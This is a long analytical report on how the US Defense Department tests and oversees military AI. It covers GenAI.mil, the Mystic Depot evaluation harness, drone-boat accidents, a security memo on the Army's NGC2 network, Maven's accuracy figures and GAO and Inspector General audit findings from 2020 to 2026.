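There is still a serious case for speed. Delays can lead to deaths, and AI models improve so quickly that a model that has gone through six months of approvals may be worse, and even less reliable, than an untested successor. Some faults also appear only when many people use a system for real work.

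West's Drone Dominance program shows that fast buying can include real tests. Experienced operators design the contests and fly the competing drones, often after only two hours of preparation. The first contest involved more than 300 flights, and the program planned $1.1 billion in purchases to attract companies. The contests have much of the realism that Congress wanted from operational testing, but they do not establish high reliability. If the 25 finalists shared the flights equally, each made about a dozen, and even a dozen flawless flights would support a claim of only about 78% reliability at 95% confidence.

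The department's preferred evidence is the war with Iran, which it calls Operation Epic Fury. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, wrote that Maven Smart System and a related data platform had enabled US forces to strike upwards of 13,000 targets and had cut targeting times "from days into seconds". He told the subcommittee that the strikes took place over 38 days, or more than 340 a day. "The question now is not whether it works," he wrote. But these figures measure output, not how many of the targets were correct, and Stanley gave no error rate. US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school during the same war.

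At the hearing, Representative Sara Jacobs asked which policy ensured human responsibility when software like Maven flagged targets, since the autonomous weapons directive covers only individual weapon systems. Stanley replied that robust policies on the use of lethal force predated AI, and that his office viewed AI like any other technology. When she asked about civilian harm, he said it was not the research and engineering organization's responsibility, but that his office considered the risks "every day". His answer is right about legal responsibility, but it gives commanders no indication of how often the software is wrong.

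Hegseth's comparison also leaves out ways to speed up testing without accepting worse systems, such as sharing evidence between services, building better simulators or hiring more testers. A new model that is better on average can still fail at something the old one did well, and an enemy will look for that failure. The case for speed is strongest for office software, whose users can often spot and correct mistakes, and weakest for weapons, whose mistakes may be permanent. The strategy applies to both, although in 2019 the Defense Innovation Board had recommended sorting AI uses by risk.

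### What the department and Congress built alongside it

**GenAI.mil** is the strategy's most visible success. Hegseth launched the website in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini model, and announced in January that xAI's Grok would be added. In a talk reported by Aerospace America, Michael said that fewer than 50,000 of the department's 3 million people used AI at work when he took over the AI office; in May 2026 he said it had been 80,000. He testified that GenAI.mil had by then attracted 1.4 million users in five months, who had entered 69 million prompts and built 100,000 agents, AI programs that carry out tasks. Stanley's written statement for the same hearing gave lower totals of 1.2 million users and 60,000 agents.

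The growth is impressive, but 69 million prompts is only about 50 per user, or ten a month. Stanley wrote that more than 30,000 people had received training, less than 3% of the users he counted. He also wrote that some agents give real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict, where a wrong answer stated confidently could do serious harm. GenAI.mil neither adds nor removes a formal check. A single platform could make oversight easier, because the AI office could test each model once before offering it to everyone. But GenAI.mil has also spread generative AI much faster than the department has written binding rules for testing it.

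**The evaluation harness,** a project called Mystic Depot, would add a check by running the same tests on any vendor's model. The Defense Innovation Unit asked companies to propose the software, along with methods for creating the government's own benchmarks. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* gives a deadline of March 24, 2026. The benchmarks must cover classified work and resist gaming, and the harness must support tests that attack the model and tests of AI agents. It should also show whether people and AI working together do better than either alone.

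The department needs something like this to do any meaningful testing within a 30-day deadline. It would also free the department from relying on vendors' own scores. Its value as a check depends on whether a bad result can keep a model off the network, but the published description covers only how to measure models. Ender's Foundry, one of the seven pace-setting projects, could also help by providing better simulations, if testers as well as tacticians get to use them.

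The defense authorization act that became law on December 18, 2025, adds several checks, which Courtney summarizes. Section 1533 requires the Secretary to set up a team by June 2026 to assess AI models. The team must write a department-wide framework with performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use. Section 1512 requires a security policy within 180 days that addresses threats such as model tampering and malicious prompts. Section 1513 requires a framework of security standards. The act also requires "sandbox" environments for trying out AI and a steering committee on AI's future.

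The board cannot waive the department's duty to write these documents, but it may be able to waive the standards in them, because standards that officials write to satisfy a statute are usually still department policy. Congress would have to put a specific test into law to protect it fully.

**The software instruction** of September 2026 adds checks too. It allows developers to use AI to write code but treats the result as "unverified input", according to *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026). A person must approve AI-generated changes to functions critical to safety or security. Teams must record which models and versions they used, which puts the old principle of traceability into practice. Before deploying an AI system, the services and agencies must verify that it performs well enough, and they must keep monitoring its performance afterward.

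The department issued these binding rules eight months into a campaign against bureaucratic barriers, so the strategy did not stop officials from writing new safeguards. But each service or agency decides which risks matter and what to require for each use. The board can also waive the instruction because it is a non-statutory rule.

**The manager for uncrewed systems** both adds and removes a check. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), Hegseth's memorandum of June 29, put one official in charge of most drones, counter-drone systems, and the software for autonomy and swarming. Current major programs are exempt. The manager reports to the Deputy Secretary and approves programs at their main decision points. The same person sets safety certification standards, oversees operational tests, decides when a system is ready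 for mass production, and may halt the fielding of any system as far as the law allows.

The power to halt fielding is a stronger check than any the Responsible AI program had, but it belongs to the manager responsible for getting drones into service quickly, in an organization whose founding document states that "Speed of execution is paramount." Congress created the operational test office partly to separate these jobs. The test director keeps statutory powers over drone programs on the oversight list, but for many cheap drones the manager may be both the buyer and the main evaluator. The manager's staff are exempt from hiring freezes and layoffs, while the test office's staff are not. On July 1 a Pentagon spokesperson would not tell DefenseScoop whether the manager's post had even an interim holder.

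**Autonomous Warfare Command** could concentrate authority further. Hegseth announced plans for it on September 30, 2026, and chose West to lead the team setting it up. A November 30 memo obtained by Vincent gives the command the mission of working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain" affordable uncrewed systems. The command is to begin operating by October 1, 2027. West's team wants it to have "service-like" powers, including the authority to buy equipment.

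Nobody has yet said publicly who would test what the command buys. Troops who will fight with a drone have good reason to reject one that doesn't work, so a command that buys for its own units could be a demanding customer. But if it also ran its own tests, it would lack even the limited separation that the services keep between their testers and their development offices. Creating a new combatant command requires legislation, so Congress could decide who does the testing. West's team is due to discuss the proposed powers with lawmakers by December 31. If Congress does not act, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

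## What tests of particular AI systems found, and what followed

Few of the department's AI systems have a public test record. Three of the most complete records since 2024 cover a group of small Navy drone boats, the Army's new battlefield command network, and Maven. Each system had a serious weakness, but the responses differed. The department reportedly paused one software supplier's contract for the boats, the Army had the network's software repaired while trials continued, and Maven kept gaining users.

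These three cases are not a representative sample. Reporters obtained videos of a collision between two of the boats and a leaked memo on the network's security, while the Army invited journalists to watch the network at work in the desert. Because leaks tend to reveal embarrassing failures and press visits tend to show successes, a classifier that passed its tests without incident would probably attract neither, and a secret one that failed badly might never become public. The cases can show how officials respond to a known fault, but not how often military AI fails or how many faults go undetected.

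The operational test office (DOT&E) reports each year on programs that did well and programs that did badly, but its fiscal 2025 report has no separate entry for any of the three. The report's totals for all kinds of systems still offer a basis for comparison. DOT&E judged the testing of 26 systems and found it adequate for 16, partially adequate for six and inadequate for four. The reasons included early fielding without an operational test, and test articles that differed from what troops received. In ten of its 28 system evaluations, the office had too little data for a full assessment. It also took the rare step of rejecting one test plan and one master plan that year, because there were not enough resources to check that the simulations were realistic.

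### Two accidents with drone boats

The Navy wants fleets of uncrewed speedboats that can move in swarms without human command. Ukraine has used simpler boats, mostly steered by remote control and costing about $250,000 each, to neutralize much of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. The American versions can cost up to a few million dollars each, partly because they are meant to do more by themselves.

In July 2025 the Navy tested boats from two companies, Saronic and BlackSea, off the California coast. One boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another boat hit it and vaulted over its deck, according to Reuters, which obtained videos of the collision. A few weeks earlier, in another test, a BlackSea boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. Rescuers pulled him out, and he declined medical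 attention.

A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from a combination of software failures and human error. Communication had broken down between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from another supplier. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment, so this explanation comes from one anonymous source.

After the collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, which had acquired the technology for the tests, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the autonomy software suppliers. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters about the pause, but the Pentagon did not confirm it. L3Harris said it stood behind its product. The timing suggests a connection, but no public evidence shows that the company's software caused either accident. The Navy's purchasing office for the boats also came under review because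 of a series of setbacks, according to four people. (The Navy had already fired the admiral who led that office, but over a complaint that its inspector general had substantiated, not over the tests.)

Reuters reported no halt in buying the boats themselves. The Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month. The tests therefore seem to have affected a software supplier more than the fleet. That may have been the right response if the hulls were sound and the fault lay in how the software communicated with them. But the Navy would then be buying boats before it had reliable software to steer them.

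These tests were useful because the faults appeared in friendly waters and nobody was seriously hurt. In April, the same purchasing office had called a demonstration of BlackSea's control software "a major step forward", but a successful demonstration shows only that a system can work once. The summer's tests revealed some of the ways it could fail, though outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate because they do not know how many hours or runs the boats completed without trouble.

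The Army had been more cautious with its Air Launched Effects drones, canceling their 2024 demonstration because the technology was immature. The Navy's approach was riskier but taught it more, though the Navy might have learned some of the same lessons on land. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* recommends a simulated range that runs an autonomous system's real hardware and software under realistic conditions. Such a range could expose a breakdown in communication between a boat and its autonomy software before anyone tows the boat out to sea. DOT&E also wants ranges with enough safe space, radio spectrum and instruments to test several uncrewed systems together.

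### A security official's warning about the Army network

Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) is the Army's planned replacement for much of its battlefield network. It combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors in one interface that shows commanders where their troops are and helps them plan operations, manage radios and fly drones. Some of the applications use AI. The defense company Anduril won a $100 million contract for a prototype, with partners including Palantir and Microsoft. Anduril said it had a version working in a field test eight weeks later.

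On September 5, 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorizing the NGC2 prototype on security grounds, criticized it in a memo. "We cannot control who sees what," he warned (quoted in Stone, 2025, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'*). He wrote that the Army should treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an enemy could gain lasting, undetectable access. He explained that there seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight" (quoted in Pomerleau, *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*).

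The table compares his main findings with what Army officials have said since.

| Chiulli's finding, September 2025 | Later statements by Army officials |
|---|---|
| Any authorized user could open every application and all data, whatever their clearance | The Army has mitigated several of the risks; soldiers log in once, with layered security controls in the background |
| The system kept no log of what users did | Monitoring tools noticed one application behaving unusually and isolated it |
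| Some outside companies' applications had not had an Army security assessment | Every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before use |
| One application had 25 high-severity flaws, and three others had more than 200 flaws each that still needed assessment | By early October 2025, probably only one application still had vulnerabilities |

Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, told Stone that developers had fixed many of the problems within days or weeks. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) describes the application reviews, monitoring and log-ins.

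These answers are encouraging but incomplete. Isolating a suspicious application is different from recording which secret files a soldier has opened, and Axios did not report whether the isolated application had been compromised. The assurances also all come from the organization buying the system. Anduril called the memo an "outdated snapshot", and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Neither statement necessarily contradicts Chiulli, who was assessing an early version of the whole system, including other companies' applications.

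This is still one of the clearest public cases of a check on a military AI system leading to repairs. Chiulli, who worked for the Army's chief information officer, saw the results of code scans and described the problems in a memo. The repairs were probably not just a reaction to bad publicity, because developers had fixed many of the problems by the time the press reported the memo, about four weeks after it was written. Army leaders also told Axios that security requirements had kept some vendors out of the system, but did not name the vendors.

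The memo led to changes in the software and in the procedures for admitting applications, but it does not appear to have slowed the program. The Army continued the monthly trials that had started in August. In October, Garciga expected that Palantir's cloud service, on which the network relies, might get permission within a week to deploy software updates faster.

Weaknesses like those described in the memo are common in systems from all sorts of suppliers. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E judged only six of 12 systems survivable, up from an average of 30% over the previous nine years, and the failures were mainly due to cyber vulnerabilities. Critics of Silicon Valley's "move fast" approach took the memo as evidence for their case. Speed may have aggravated the problem in NGC2, though slower programs also fail in this way.

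Chiulli's warning came out of the ordinary process for approving software on military networks. Public accounts of the warning don't mention the department's AI principles, toolkit or test manual. The 2026 AI strategy lists network approvals among the "blockers" to eliminate, but a program that had skipped this approval could have gone into the field with every user able to read everything.

### Ten thousand soldiers in the desert

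The Army gave NGC2 to two divisions to test whether it helps troops fight. The 4th Infantry Division used Anduril's version in the monthly trials, in a larger rehearsal in May 2026, and in a ten-day mock battle in California's Mojave Desert in July. The 25th Infantry Division tried a rival version from Lockheed Martin.

The operational test office supports this approach. In DOT&E's *Director's Introduction*, written in early 2025, acting director Raymond O'Toole argued that software and AI are too complex to test adequately "in dedicated operational tests alone". He wanted testers to draw on training, large exercises and even operations. In an exercise, testers can see how a system performs with tired soldiers, bad weather and equipment that has to work together. But the exercise also has to train the division, so testers may not be able to repeat a failed step or push a system until it breaks.

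The Army Test and Evaluation Command wrote detailed reports on several of the trials. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) summarizes the report on a trial held in January and February 2026. The evaluators found progress in the AI applications and in sharing data with allies, and judged the radio and satellite links resilient and effective. However, the trial did not stress those links to their full capacity. The evaluators planned to examine later how the system coped with disrupted communications, which a capable enemy would try to cause. GAO's summary gives no error rate for any AI application, so the trial's public results are more informative about the network than about the AI running on it.

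Anduril published an account of a live-fire exercise in Colorado, where soldiers used its software for 26 howitzer missions alongside crews using the older system. The company wrote that one team struggled with delays while the other fired "digitally in seconds". The side-by-side comparison is a good design, but the account comes from the seller and covers speed rather than accuracy.

About 10,000 soldiers took part in the July exercise, trying more than 90 technologies. DefenseScoop's *'Ready, but not done'* (2026), whose reporter spent four days there, found that troops liked the live tracking of friendly forces and some of the AI-backed applications, but complained that hardware overheated, some applications left out data they needed, and connections failed fairly often. Some soldiers cooled their antennas with T-shirts soaked in iced water. Axios reported that others kept maps on whiteboards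 as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets.

Users had already forced at least one change. An earlier version made soldiers repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pushed the vendors to redesign it so that soldiers had to log in only once. A check against the specifications might not have caught this problem, because the password system worked as its designers intended. The example shows why the law requires typical military users in operational tests.

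General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's acting chief of staff, promised to "walk away" from anything that did not live up to its advertising. Officials said they might drop redundant applications and poor hardware, but they did not name any, so it is not yet possible to check whether the exercise led the Army to reject anything.

The main purchasing decision had come a month earlier, on June 22, when the Army announced that Anduril would lead work on the network's common data layer, which supplies information to all the applications. Lockheed moved into a supporting role, helping to put Anduril's product into use. The decision was part of a ten-year contract worth up to $20 billion. The U.S. Army's *Army and industry align on common data baseline* (2026) presents it as following trials in both divisions.

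The public evidence is too thin to say confidently that testing led the Army to choose the better of the two products, though it may have. The Army released no scores for either version, and the comparison was uneven. According to GAO, the 4th Infantry Division tested Anduril's software with the full set of new equipment, while the 25th tested Lockheed's on hardware from an earlier upgrade. If Lockheed's version did worse, the older hardware may have been partly responsible. The Army also chose before the July desert exercise, the most demanding trial of the series, so any weakness in the data layer that appeared there came too late to affect the choice.

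After the exercise, Army leaders declared the network "ready to scale" (U.S. Army, *Army leaders*). One of them said the biggest risk was moving too slowly. I Corps, which focuses on the Pacific, was due to receive the network next. In October the Army awarded nine companies $93.6 million for more applications (Ceder (2026), *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). A week later, the head of the formation responsible for fielding the network said the rollout's timing would depend on available resources (Ceder (2026), *Timing to roll out US Army's NGC2 depends on funds, commander says*).

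The Army tentatively plans to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. Equipping the 4th Infantry Division alone cost an estimated $1 billion or more, so a fault found after several divisions have the equipment could be very expensive to fix. Sending the software out first would limit that risk. Joe Welch, the acquisition official in charge, said it would be easier to provide the data and applications to higher headquarters than to provide the radios and small computers that front-line units need. Those kinds of equipment also had trouble with the heat.

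### Maven in snow

Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for the department's Maven system. Maven's rate fell to 30% in snowy conditions, according to the Kyiv Independent.

The first Maven algorithm went to the Middle East in December 2017, after six months of development. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into combat trials, it was identifying people, vehicles and types of building with about 80% accuracy. That is higher than the later figure, but the difference does not show that Maven got worse, because the two figures involve different objects, sensors and places.

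Bloomberg's figures don't count false alarms, such as tractors labeled as tanks. If they measure recall, the share of actual tanks that Maven identified, they don't measure precision, the share of its tank identifications that were correct. Precision matters at least as much to a commander deciding whether to fire.

The effect of the missed tanks depends on how people use the software. If analysts search all the images themselves and use Maven as a second check, they should find at least the 84 of every 100 tanks they would have found alone, as long as the software does not make them careless. But Maven was bought because analysts had far too much video to watch. If they look only at what Maven flags, they can find at most 60 tanks, or 30 in snow. If they also miss 16% of the flagged tanks, the 60 falls to about 50. Having a person check every detection can remove false alarms, but it cannot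 recover tanks that Maven did not flag.

In August 2024 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which had taken over Maven's imagery work in 2023, announced a pilot program to accredit computer vision models for national security use. It aimed to set a government standard for the models' robustness and reliability (DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024)). The agency wrote formal criteria and a standard model card. By 2025 it had accredited two models, one of them from Maven, MeriTalk reported. That is a modest start, given that Maven by then had more than 20,000 active users, over twice as many as at the start of the year. Accreditation could become one of the department's better AI checks if units had to use accredited models.

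Officials' later claims for Maven mostly concern speed. In May 2025 the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that one unit's targeting cell had cut the time from detecting a target to engaging it "from hours to minutes" in an exercise, according to Breaking Defense (2025). An interviewee from the program told The Cipher Brief that the best way to judge a year was how quickly the models processed images, and that delays had fallen by 80% in a year. Speed has military value because a mobile missile launcher may be gone within minutes, but these figures, like the later strike totals from Iran, don't measure accuracy.

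*Air Force Tests Combat Use of Palantir's Maven AI System* (Smith, 2025) reports that in early 2025 an Air Force squadron at Nellis combined Maven with another AI system, Maverick, to test whether they could improve the speed, scale and accuracy of targeting. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps had developed much of the Maven Smart System through its own series of exercises, called Scarlet Dragon, which Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* presents as a success. Having soldiers and programmers work side by side is a good way to make software useful, but it is less suited to judging the software independently, because the unit that helped build it has a stake in the result.

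These findings do not appear to have slowed Maven's spread. On March 11, 2026, during the war with Iran, Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command confirmed that his forces were using various AI tools to sift through data. He said people always made the final decision on whether to engage a target, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

Cooper's assurance addresses who is responsible for a strike, but not how well people catch the software's mistakes. A useful measure would be how often officers rejected targets that the software had helped to identify. A very low rate could mean that the software was excellent or that officers were approving its suggestions without much thought, so an investigator would also need to know how many of the approved targets were wrong. The investigator could look for these figures in Central Command's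 strike records and damage assessments. The mistaken strike on the girls' school doesn't show how well officers catch the software's mistakes, because AI's part in it, if any, is not publicly known.

Two days before Cooper spoke, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg had signed a memo to make the Maven Smart System a formal program, with its own budget line, by the end of September. The change would enable "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability for performance, according to Bloomberg (2026). The reform is sensible because testers can hold a program to a plan when it has a permanent manager and budget. But it came more than eight years after Maven's first deployment, when troops were already using the system in a major war.

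The memo also moved responsibility for running Maven from NGA to the AI office, DefenseScoop (2026) reported. The power to authorize the system on security grounds, which Chiulli had for the Army's network, went to the research and engineering organization, which includes the AI office. NGA had also held both responsibilities, so the authorizing official was no more separate from the program before the change. Unlike NGA, however, the research and engineering organization has the main task of getting AI into use quickly, and an official there who wrote a memo like Chiulli's would be criticizing one of the organization's most prominent programs.

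## What auditors found, 2020 to October 2026

GAO works for Congress, and the Defense Department's Inspector General does not work for any of the offices that buy or promote AI, so neither auditor has a product to field or an adoption target to meet. Between June 2020 and October 2026, they published seven reports on how the department governs AI, with 53 recommendations in total. The department has carried out most of these, but the completed ones mainly called for computer security fixes and new documents. The reports contain very little evidence about whether any AI system was safe or worked well.

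### What an auditor can demand

Title 31 of the US Code gives GAO a right to federal agencies' records, and GAO can sue an agency that withholds them. After GAO makes a recommendation, the agency has 180 days to tell Congress in writing what it has done in response. The Inspector General also has a right to the department's records. The Secretary can stop an Inspector General audit to protect certain military and intelligence secrets, but must explain the decision to Congress.

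Neither auditor can order the department to change anything. This limit is sensible because an auditor who ordered a program to adopt a particular test would later have to judge the results of that order. Instead, auditors publish recommendations and later check whether the department has followed them. Their influence depends on officials' wish to avoid embarrassment and on Congress's willingness to legislate.

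The Inspector General's terms can make progress look greater than it is. In DoD OIG's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data and Technology* (2020), a recommendation is "resolved" once managers have agreed to act or have proposed a suitable fix, even if they have not started work. It is "closed" only once the auditors have verified the work. In 2020 managers had 30 days to answer the unresolved recommendations and 90 days to send evidence on the resolved ones, but the auditors could not penalize anyone for being late.

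AI is a small part of what these auditors cover. In the six months to September 2025, the Inspector General's office made 353 recommendations in 93 reports and advisories on all subjects, according to DoD OIG (2026).

### The first audit, 2020

The Inspector General's staff planned to look for gaps in how the department governed, protected and owned its AI data and technology, but soon found that it had no department-wide system of AI governance to audit. They examined its progress toward one instead, and also checked computer security at four components and two contractors.

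Progress on governance was slow. Congress had told the department to define AI by August 2019, but in March 2020 the department still had no standard definition. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center also missed its deadline that month to deliver a formal governance structure. Its officials said they had no authority to coordinate other organizations' AI work until October 2019, when the Deputy Secretary named their director as the senior official for it. Until then they had concentrated on hiring staff, starting projects and adopting the ethical principles. That is a fair excuse for the center's first 16 months, but it reflects badly on the leaders who set up the center without that authority.

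The auditors asked five organizations to define AI and got five different answers. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, a technical manager listed a missile project as AI, but the project's own manager disagreed because the missiles flew in predefined formations. A rule for "AI projects" will not bind many people if managers can say in good faith that their projects are not AI.

The department's chief information officer, who responded for the center, resisted the call for a standard definition. He cited a study by the research organization RAND, which had concluded that enforcing one would probably be neither feasible nor helpful. The Navy and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency preferred a tiered definition. Their preference was reasonable, since one broad category would group maintenance forecasts with weapons. But the department still needed some rule for counting its projects. A list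 that its cost assessment office had begun in 2018 included projects that were no longer running.

Poor coordination also led to overlapping work. The Marine Corps was developing a tool to identify marines at risk of suicide while the Army was using data analytics for the same purpose, and the auditors suggested that the two services could build one tool together.

The security findings were the most concrete. The components and contractors did not consistently enforce strong passwords, lock idle systems, scan for viruses or monitor their networks for suspicious activity. Of the 34 recommendations, 27 dealt with security and seven with governance. At publication, the auditors had closed three and reached agreement on 23. The other eight were unresolved, including all five for the Navy, which disputed a finding about physical security and did not respond to the recommendations individually.

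In his comments, the director of the Army's AI task force warned that nobody can predict an AI system's behavior in every scenario and that enemies can exploit the gaps. The auditors replied that a security classification guide, which tells staff what information to keep secret, should address his concerns. Such a guide might keep a model's weaknesses from leaking, but it would not find or fix them.

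DoD OIG's public list of open recommendations now includes only three from this audit, and none concerns governance. They cover passwords and multifactor authentication, monitoring for unusual activity, and the physical security of data centers. These match the three that the Marine Corps still had to complete in 2020, although the listed text names all four services. The department therefore seems to have finished 31 of the 34, on dates that are not public. In 2025 Gabriele Chiulli found a similar weakness in the Army's prototype battlefield network, which kept no log of what its users did.

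### GAO on plans, purchases and people

In March 2022 GAO reported on nine of the department's AI strategies and plans. None fully described the resources AI would need or the risks of adopting it, and the department's inventory of AI projects left out classified ones. The department agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations and has carried out six, mostly by issuing documents. It carried out three of them by issuing a new strategy in November 2023 and guidance for implementing it in March 2024.

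Two of the completed recommendations were counted as "implemented" even though the department dropped the platform they concerned. GAO had asked for a roadmap for the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for developing AI, and for bringing users onto it. The department produced a roadmap that moved key parts of the platform to Advana, its data analytics program. By September 2025 it had stopped supporting the platform and was offering alternatives. GAO accepted this and closed the recommendation, which was sensible because the department had no reason to recruit users for a product it had replaced.

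In the second example, GAO had asked the department to establish common terms for AI work, and closed the recommendation after the AI office issued a memo on terminology in September 2023. But when GAO later followed up on a separate audit of the workforce, it found that the department's plans still used inconsistent terms, such as "innovation workforce" and "digital talent".

GAO's seventh recommendation was to settle who does what when different parts of the department work together on AI. Officials said in 2024 that the AI office would soon have a charter, followed by a directive on the components' roles. The charter appeared that November, but the directive was still missing in August 2025, when Feinberg moved the AI office and the charter needed an update. Bot Mutiny reports that the recommendation was still open in May 2026, more than four years after GAO made it.

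GAO's next audit, in June 2023, dealt with buying AI. GAO asked 13 private companies how they buy AI and identified 31 factors they consider. It sorted these into five groups, one of which is testing and evaluating proposed solutions, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. GAO found that the department had no comparable guidance of its own and no timeline for writing any, though some offices had produced informal advice. For example, one purchasing marketplace urged buyers to consider data rights when negotiating contracts.

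The department agreed to write an instruction by September 2024. GAO had asked the Army, Navy and Air Force to write their own guidance after that, so any delay to the department's instruction also delayed theirs. GAO lists all four recommendations as open, although its notes on them seem to date from the winter of 2023–24 and may miss later work. In 2026, Lugo and Davis still found gaps in the software route's instructions.

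In December 2023 GAO reported that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce or the jobs that required AI skills. The department had defined AI work roles, but nobody was responsible for entering them in its personnel systems. Without that information, it probably could not tell whether it had enough people to test AI, or how many it lost in a round of layoffs.

The department partly agreed with GAO's three recommendations. In August 2024 it promised to code the roles by September 2026 and finish the remaining work by March 2027, but said it needed more money. GAO had heard nothing further by September 2025. It counted two recommendations as open and one as partially addressed.

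### The overdue charter

The Inspector General returned to the subject in November 2024 with *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s...* (DoD OIG, 2024), which was originally going to cover both the AI office's policies and the AI products it bought and developed. The evaluators found the policies so unfinished that they dropped the product review, which was more likely to involve examining an actual system. They said they would consider looking at products in future.

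The AI office's charter had been due on June 1, 2022, and was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed the amount of coordination it needed and a shortage of staff to publish policy. More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four organizations that the AI office had absorbed, and the new draft policies dealt with only six of those documents. The AI office and the chief information officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and each worried that the other's responsibilities overlapped with its own.

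The evaluators recommended finishing a plan for carrying out the 2023 strategy, and the charter with its accompanying instruction. The AI office neither agreed nor disagreed, but objected that its guidance on the strategy was already in use and did not need a formal signature. The objection has some merit. A working group had met twice under the guidance, with people from 44 organizations, and GAO credited the department with sharing it in March 2024, though the Inspector General's evaluators still considered it a draft in June. Working without a charter is harder than working from an unsigned plan, because other offices need to know what the AI office is entitled to ask of them.

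The evaluation may have helped. The evaluators wrote that the AI office increased its policy efforts after they arrived, and in March 2024 the office took over two data-sharing policies that suited it better than their previous owner. The charter came out 29 months late, in the same month as the evaluators' report. Feinberg's reorganization made it out of date nine months later.

### Lessons from buying AI

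In April 2026 GAO reported on AI purchases across the government. Agencies were supposed to share what they learned through an online repository, but officials at the Defense Department and three other agencies said they were not prepared to, because their policies did not require anyone to collect lessons. GAO pointed out that buyers could therefore miss useful practices, such as contract terms on data rights or testing requirements. It had raised the same subjects with the department in 2023.

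k4i's *Federal Agencies Are Buying AI Fast—and Making Expensive Mistakes* adds that GAO looked closely at 13 purchases, including generative AI chatbots at the Air Force, and that testing was one of six recurring difficulties. All four agencies agreed to change their policies. Two civilian agencies, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, set target dates in the summer of 2026, but no date for the Defense Department is publicly known.

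This failure to pass on lessons does more harm with AI than with most purchases. If one program discovers too late that its contract gives it no right to see the training data, the next program can avoid the mistake by adding a single clause, but only if someone tells its staff about the problem.

### The October 2026 study

GAO published the most detailed audit on October 14, 2026, after the Senate Armed Services Committee asked it to review how the department was putting its Responsible AI guidance into practice. GAO examined ten components and one use of AI in each. Bot Mutiny lists the components as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency.

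The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). It ended on the day Feinberg moved the AI office, five months before Hegseth's AI strategy. GAO updated its summaries of the ten cases with information through March 2026, but the survey answers mostly describe the department before speed became its official priority.

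| Subject | What the ten components reported |
|---|---|
| Governance of the selected system | All ten had taken at least one step |
| Oversight bodies | Nine had set one up in their guidance or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven had taken steps to set them up in guidance |
| Formal requirements | Four said that none matched the Responsible AI tenets |
| Continuous monitoring of outputs after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
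| Operational risks | Six offices had identified some; four had not |

Nearly all of the department's components, which were supposed to do most of the governance work under this system, had at least started to build oversight bodies while the central council was dormant. But a body that exists in guidance may not have reviewed anything, and the published summaries include no example of a system that one of these bodies changed or rejected.

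The answers about requirements are more worrying. Hicks had wanted Responsible AI written into the formal requirements for new systems, but in four of the ten cases respondents could not identify any requirement that matched the tenets. Those systems may still have had demanding requirements for accuracy or range, which engineers would not think of as "Responsible AI". Even so, the department's program had no visible effect on these systems' requirements, where it could have influenced the product most.

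The three respondents who did not know about monitoring are hard to interpret, because someone else in the program may have had a good plan. But the people responsible for a system ought to know whether anyone is monitoring its outputs. It is also unclear whether the four offices without identified risks had looked for any.

The ten cases are a small part of the department, and GAO warned that they cannot represent all of it. Officials had counted 378 uses of AI but thought the department probably had more, so they still could not give a firm number six years after the Inspector General asked for a reliable list of projects. Other federal agencies must submit inventories of their AI uses, but the department is exempt, as GAO noted in a July 2025 report on generative AI.

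The study's other main finding was that the Responsible AI Working Council, where the components were supposed to share problems and solutions, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. AI office officials said they had been busy with other work, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risks. Officials from four components told GAO they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its assignments under the 2022 Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to get examples of good practice from others while building its oversight structure.

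The council has since met again. But more than five years after Hicks created it, it still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO thought it could lapse again.

The AI office was also understaffed. A 2023 memo authorized ten Responsible AI posts, including one for an AI ethicist, but only three were filled in February 2026. Officials thought the office was unlikely to fill the rest during its reorganization. The components relied on this staff for tools and advice. The Marine Corps reported that it could not get the Responsible AI tools in its classified environment, where much of the most dangerous AI presumably runs. The Air Force could not learn enough about the data or algorithms behind its suppliers' proprietary models.

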